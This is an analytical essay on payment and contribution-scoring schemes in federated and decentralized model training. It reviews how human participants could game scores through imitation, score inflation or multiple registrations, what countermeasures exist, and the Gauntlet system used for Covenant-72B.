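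The manipulation did little harm to the model. Across 45 combinations of data and scoring method, final accuracy ranged from 1.4 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher than without the manipulation. (According to the paper's text, accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the best result, but its figures show larger gaps.) The largest improvements came when participants held different numbers of classes, probably because the manipulator's poor data no longer affected the model. These results are for a single imitator with the least useful data, and if everyone imitated the group, the model would learn nothing new.

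Imitation also took between 7 and 271 times less computation than honest training on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Xu, Jia and colleagues tried six countermeasures and found all of them inadequate. Some were filters that discard or trim unusual updates. These filters are poorly suited to this problem because an imitation is less unusual than an honest update from a hospital with rare cases.

### Is raising one's own score cheating?

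Pejo and colleagues gave the manipulator much more information. It knew the server's validation data and saw the other participants' updates before sending its own. They call this a hypothetical worst case, which could arise if a participant hosted the server or intercepted its traffic. They tested GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out scores with five participants.

In one experiment, the manipulator chose its update to maximise its own score. On a small collection of census records, this raised its GTG-Shapley score in a single round by an average of 76 to 160 per cent when participants had similar data, and by 54 to 68 per cent when their data differed. The manipulation required the full validation set, and memory limits prevented a test on the larger image collection.

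In another experiment, the manipulator tried to lower a rival's score without visibly damaging the model. The manipulator needed only 1 to 3 per cent of the validation data, but its own score always fell by more than the rival's, so the strategy makes sense only for someone who gains when a rival's score falls. It was least effective when participants had similar data, because an update that hurts one of them then hurts the others too. Repeating it over several rounds made the model's loss grow out of control, which a server would easily notice.

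Raising one's own score is harder to condemn because it can also improve the model. Pejo and colleagues argue that a participant who does this deserves the higher score, since it sent a better update by the agreed measure. This is fair if the group agreed to pay only for a lower validation loss. But that would be a poor agreement, because the server has the validation data and could compute a similar update itself. The improvement is also measured on the same data the participant optimised for, so the group needs fresh data to tell how much of it is real.

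If the group agreed to pay for what members' private records contribute, the participant is cheating, because it takes a share of the payment without making that contribution. An imitator cheats in the same way. A server can reduce the incentive to cheat by training on the validation data first and then paying only for further improvement on a separate hidden sample.

### Scoring updates that the server can't see

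Under secure aggregation, the server sees only the sum of the updates, so it can't check them individually. It can still compute $g_N \cdot h$, the total to be divided, but not each participant's share. It could publish $h$ and ask each participant to report $w_i\, a_i$. The reports should add up to $g_N \cdot h$, so an inflated report would make their sum too high, but the server couldn't tell who had sent it. Publishing $h$ would also show everyone which update scores highest.

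Jaramillo Velez and colleagues propose two scores for this setting, both based on measured performance. A participant can measure four models: the one the round started from, the one with only its own update, the one with everyone's updates, and the one with everyone's but its own. Their "Fair-Private" score averages the performance gains when the participant joins first and when it joins last, as in the earlier comparison with retraining. The scores are then scaled to add up to the group's total. Participants still report their own scores.

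Under the other score, "Everybody-Else", participants report on one another. Participant $j$ measures how much all the others together add to its own update and how much they add to the starting model. The server averages these two numbers and divides the result equally among the others. It then adds up the shares each participant receives and rescales the scores so that they sum to the group's total.

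A little algebra shows what this measures. Let $V$ be the group's total gain and $\alpha_i$ the average of what participant $i$ adds when joining first and last. Participant $j$'s report then equals $V - \alpha_j$. If the $\alpha$ values add up to $V$, participant $i$ receives

$$\frac{\alpha_i + (n-2)\,V}{(n-1)^2} .$$

The ranking is therefore the same as under Fair-Private, and the two scores' rank correlations with retraining were within 0.01 of each other. However, paying by Everybody-Else is close to paying everyone equally. With nine participants, someone who adds nothing receives 10.9 per cent of the total, and someone responsible for the whole gain receives 12.5 per cent. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that participants who add nothing get paid, but consider this a minor drawback worth accepting for resistance to manipulation.

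That resistance is also incomplete. Suppose three participants always add 0, 1 and 2 points to any coalition. Their Everybody-Else scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25. If the first participant reports that the others also add nothing, the scores become 1.5, 0.5 and 1, and its pay doubles because the server divides a fixed total. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues note that participants can lower others' scores by underreporting, and suggest looking for anomalous reports or using a median. They also assume that everyone trains honestly, registers only once and doesn't collude, so their scores aren't designed to stop imitation or splitting.

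### Paying for agreement

*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* pays participants for agreeing with one another, so the server doesn't need validation data or coalitions. Participants report labels for a shared set of examples. If there is no such set, they report only the sign of each entry in their update, which indicates whether a parameter should go up or down.

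The method pairs participants at random. For each shared item, both earn one unit if their reports match, and both lose one if one participant's report on a second item matches the other's report on a third. The deduction offsets the reward for chance agreement. Suppose each item is a parameter's sign, both signs are equally common, and each participant reports the right one 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. Two honest participants agree on $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52$ per cent of shared parameters and on 50 per cent of unrelated ones, so they earn 0.02 per parameter on average. Someone who always reports "up", or guesses, earns nothing on average. Someone who reverses every sign loses 0.02 per parameter on average when paired with an honest participant.

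An older version, Correlated Agreement, pays for any reports that are statistically related. In a test where one participant reversed its signs, Correlated Agreement paid that participant in full, while the new rule paid it less than the others. But two participants who both reverse their signs still agree with each other. If a fraction $q$ of the group reverses its signs, an honest participant earns $0.02(1 - 2q)$ on average, which is positive only if fewer than half the participants are dishonest. The paper proves the 50 per cent limit for reports with two equally likely values and symmetric errors.

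The guarantees depend on further assumptions. Identical reports must be positively correlated and different ones negatively correlated, participants' errors must be independent once the truth is known, and someone who makes no effort must learn nothing useful. The last assumption is doubtful in federated learning because participants can get the last combined update, which is useful, without training. If its signs are right 70 per cent of the time, a participant who copies it agrees with an honest participant on 54 per cent of parameters and earns 0.04 per parameter, twice as much as those who trained. The rule also depends on each parameter having one correct direction for everybody, so it can underpay a hospital whose rare cases need a different one.

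### Gauntlet

*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes Gauntlet, a system that pays people in cryptocurrency for helping to train language models. It runs on the Bittensor blockchain network, and anyone can join without approval. Computers called validators score participants' model updates and post the resulting payments on the blockchain.

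For each participant it evaluates, a validator measures the loss on a random sample of text before and after applying that participant's pseudo-gradient $\Delta_i$:

$$L(\theta_t) - L(\theta_t - \beta\, \Delta_i) .$$

The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the learning rate because larger steps made the rankings less consistent. In the original system, the validator applies only the signs of the update's entries, so scaling up an update doesn't raise its score.

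This score measures what a participant adds to the empty coalition, which is only one of the contributions that the Shapley value averages, so it isn't a Shapley value. Two participants with the same useful update both get full credit, and the scores don't add up to the group's improvement. But the validator needs only two loss measurements per participant and sample, while a full Shapley calculation for 15 participants would require evaluating 32,768 coalitions.

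Since duplicates get full credit, Gauntlet needs a separate check against copying. Every round, it assigns each participant its own portion of text and tests whether the participant's update lowers the loss more on that portion than on random text. The result is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and $\mu_i$ is the running average of these results. This average tends to be positive for participants who train on their assigned text and close to zero for those who copy someone else's update.

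The check uses the same effect that biases group-alignment scores. An update contains the noise of its own batch, so it lowers the loss on that batch more than on new data. For a plain gradient step on $B$ examples, the expected difference is $\beta \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_i)/B$ to first order. This difference shrinks as $B$ grows, so a participant who also trains on a lot of additional text will pass the check less reliably, even though the loss test is meant to reward the extra training.

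Loss scores vary greatly from round to round, even for a participant who keeps doing the same thing, and validators can test only a few participants at a time. Gauntlet therefore ranks the participants tested in each round and uses the rankings to update their long-term ratings, much like chess ratings. It multiplies each participant's rating by $\mu_i$, subtracts the lowest score in the group, and pays in proportion to the square of the result. In a simulation with three participants, one behaved normally, one used twice as much data, and one had a model that was three rounds out of date. Their ratings quickly separated.

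Squaring the score is meant to discourage people from registering many times. If a participant splits its computing power between two registrations and each gets half the original score, each earns a quarter of the original payment, and together they earn half. But ratings based on ranks don't necessarily fall in proportion to computing power. If each registration keeps more than 71 per cent of the original score, the two together earn more than the original did. Assigning each registration its own text doesn't prevent this, because both can do real work on their own portions. Lidin and colleagues didn't test whether splitting was profitable.

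The first large run trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters for 20,000 rounds. Validators tested five participants per round, and the 15 with the highest overall scores supplied the updates, all with equal weight. The finished model did about as well on three standard tests as one trained conventionally for the same number of steps. That comparison doesn't measure efficiency, because the participants may have processed 100 to 200 billion tokens, while the conventional model processed 120 billion. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that some harmful behaviour may go undetected and that a participant can send one bad update before its rating falls.

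*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Gauntlet now gave a negative score to participants who reduced the loss more on random text than on their assigned text. It also scaled updates relative to their median length, so that nobody could dominate the average with a very long one. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, scored 65.6 per cent after training on nearly twice as much text, but it beat the new model on five of the other six tests.

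Outside commentary has mostly addressed the model and the feasibility of such training. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports that there were about 20 participants, each with eight high-end GPUs, and calls the model a bit old-fashioned for 2026. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds such training technically feasible at the largest scale, but unlikely to gather that much computing power this decade. Neither tests whether Gauntlet paid people correctly. A good final model doesn't show that it did, since a group with equal pay and the same checks might have trained one just as good. A direct test would compare the payments with the effect of leaving participants out, at least in a smaller run.

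Participants also have to trust whoever controls the payments. In 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder said the network's promise that no single entity controlled it was "a lie", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. The payer can also manipulate the scores. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) studies how a developer could train a model further so that the scores used to pay authors no longer reflect what their texts contributed. The experiments used a small language model and two scoring methods, and the paper doesn't argue that every such payment scheme can be manipulated this way.
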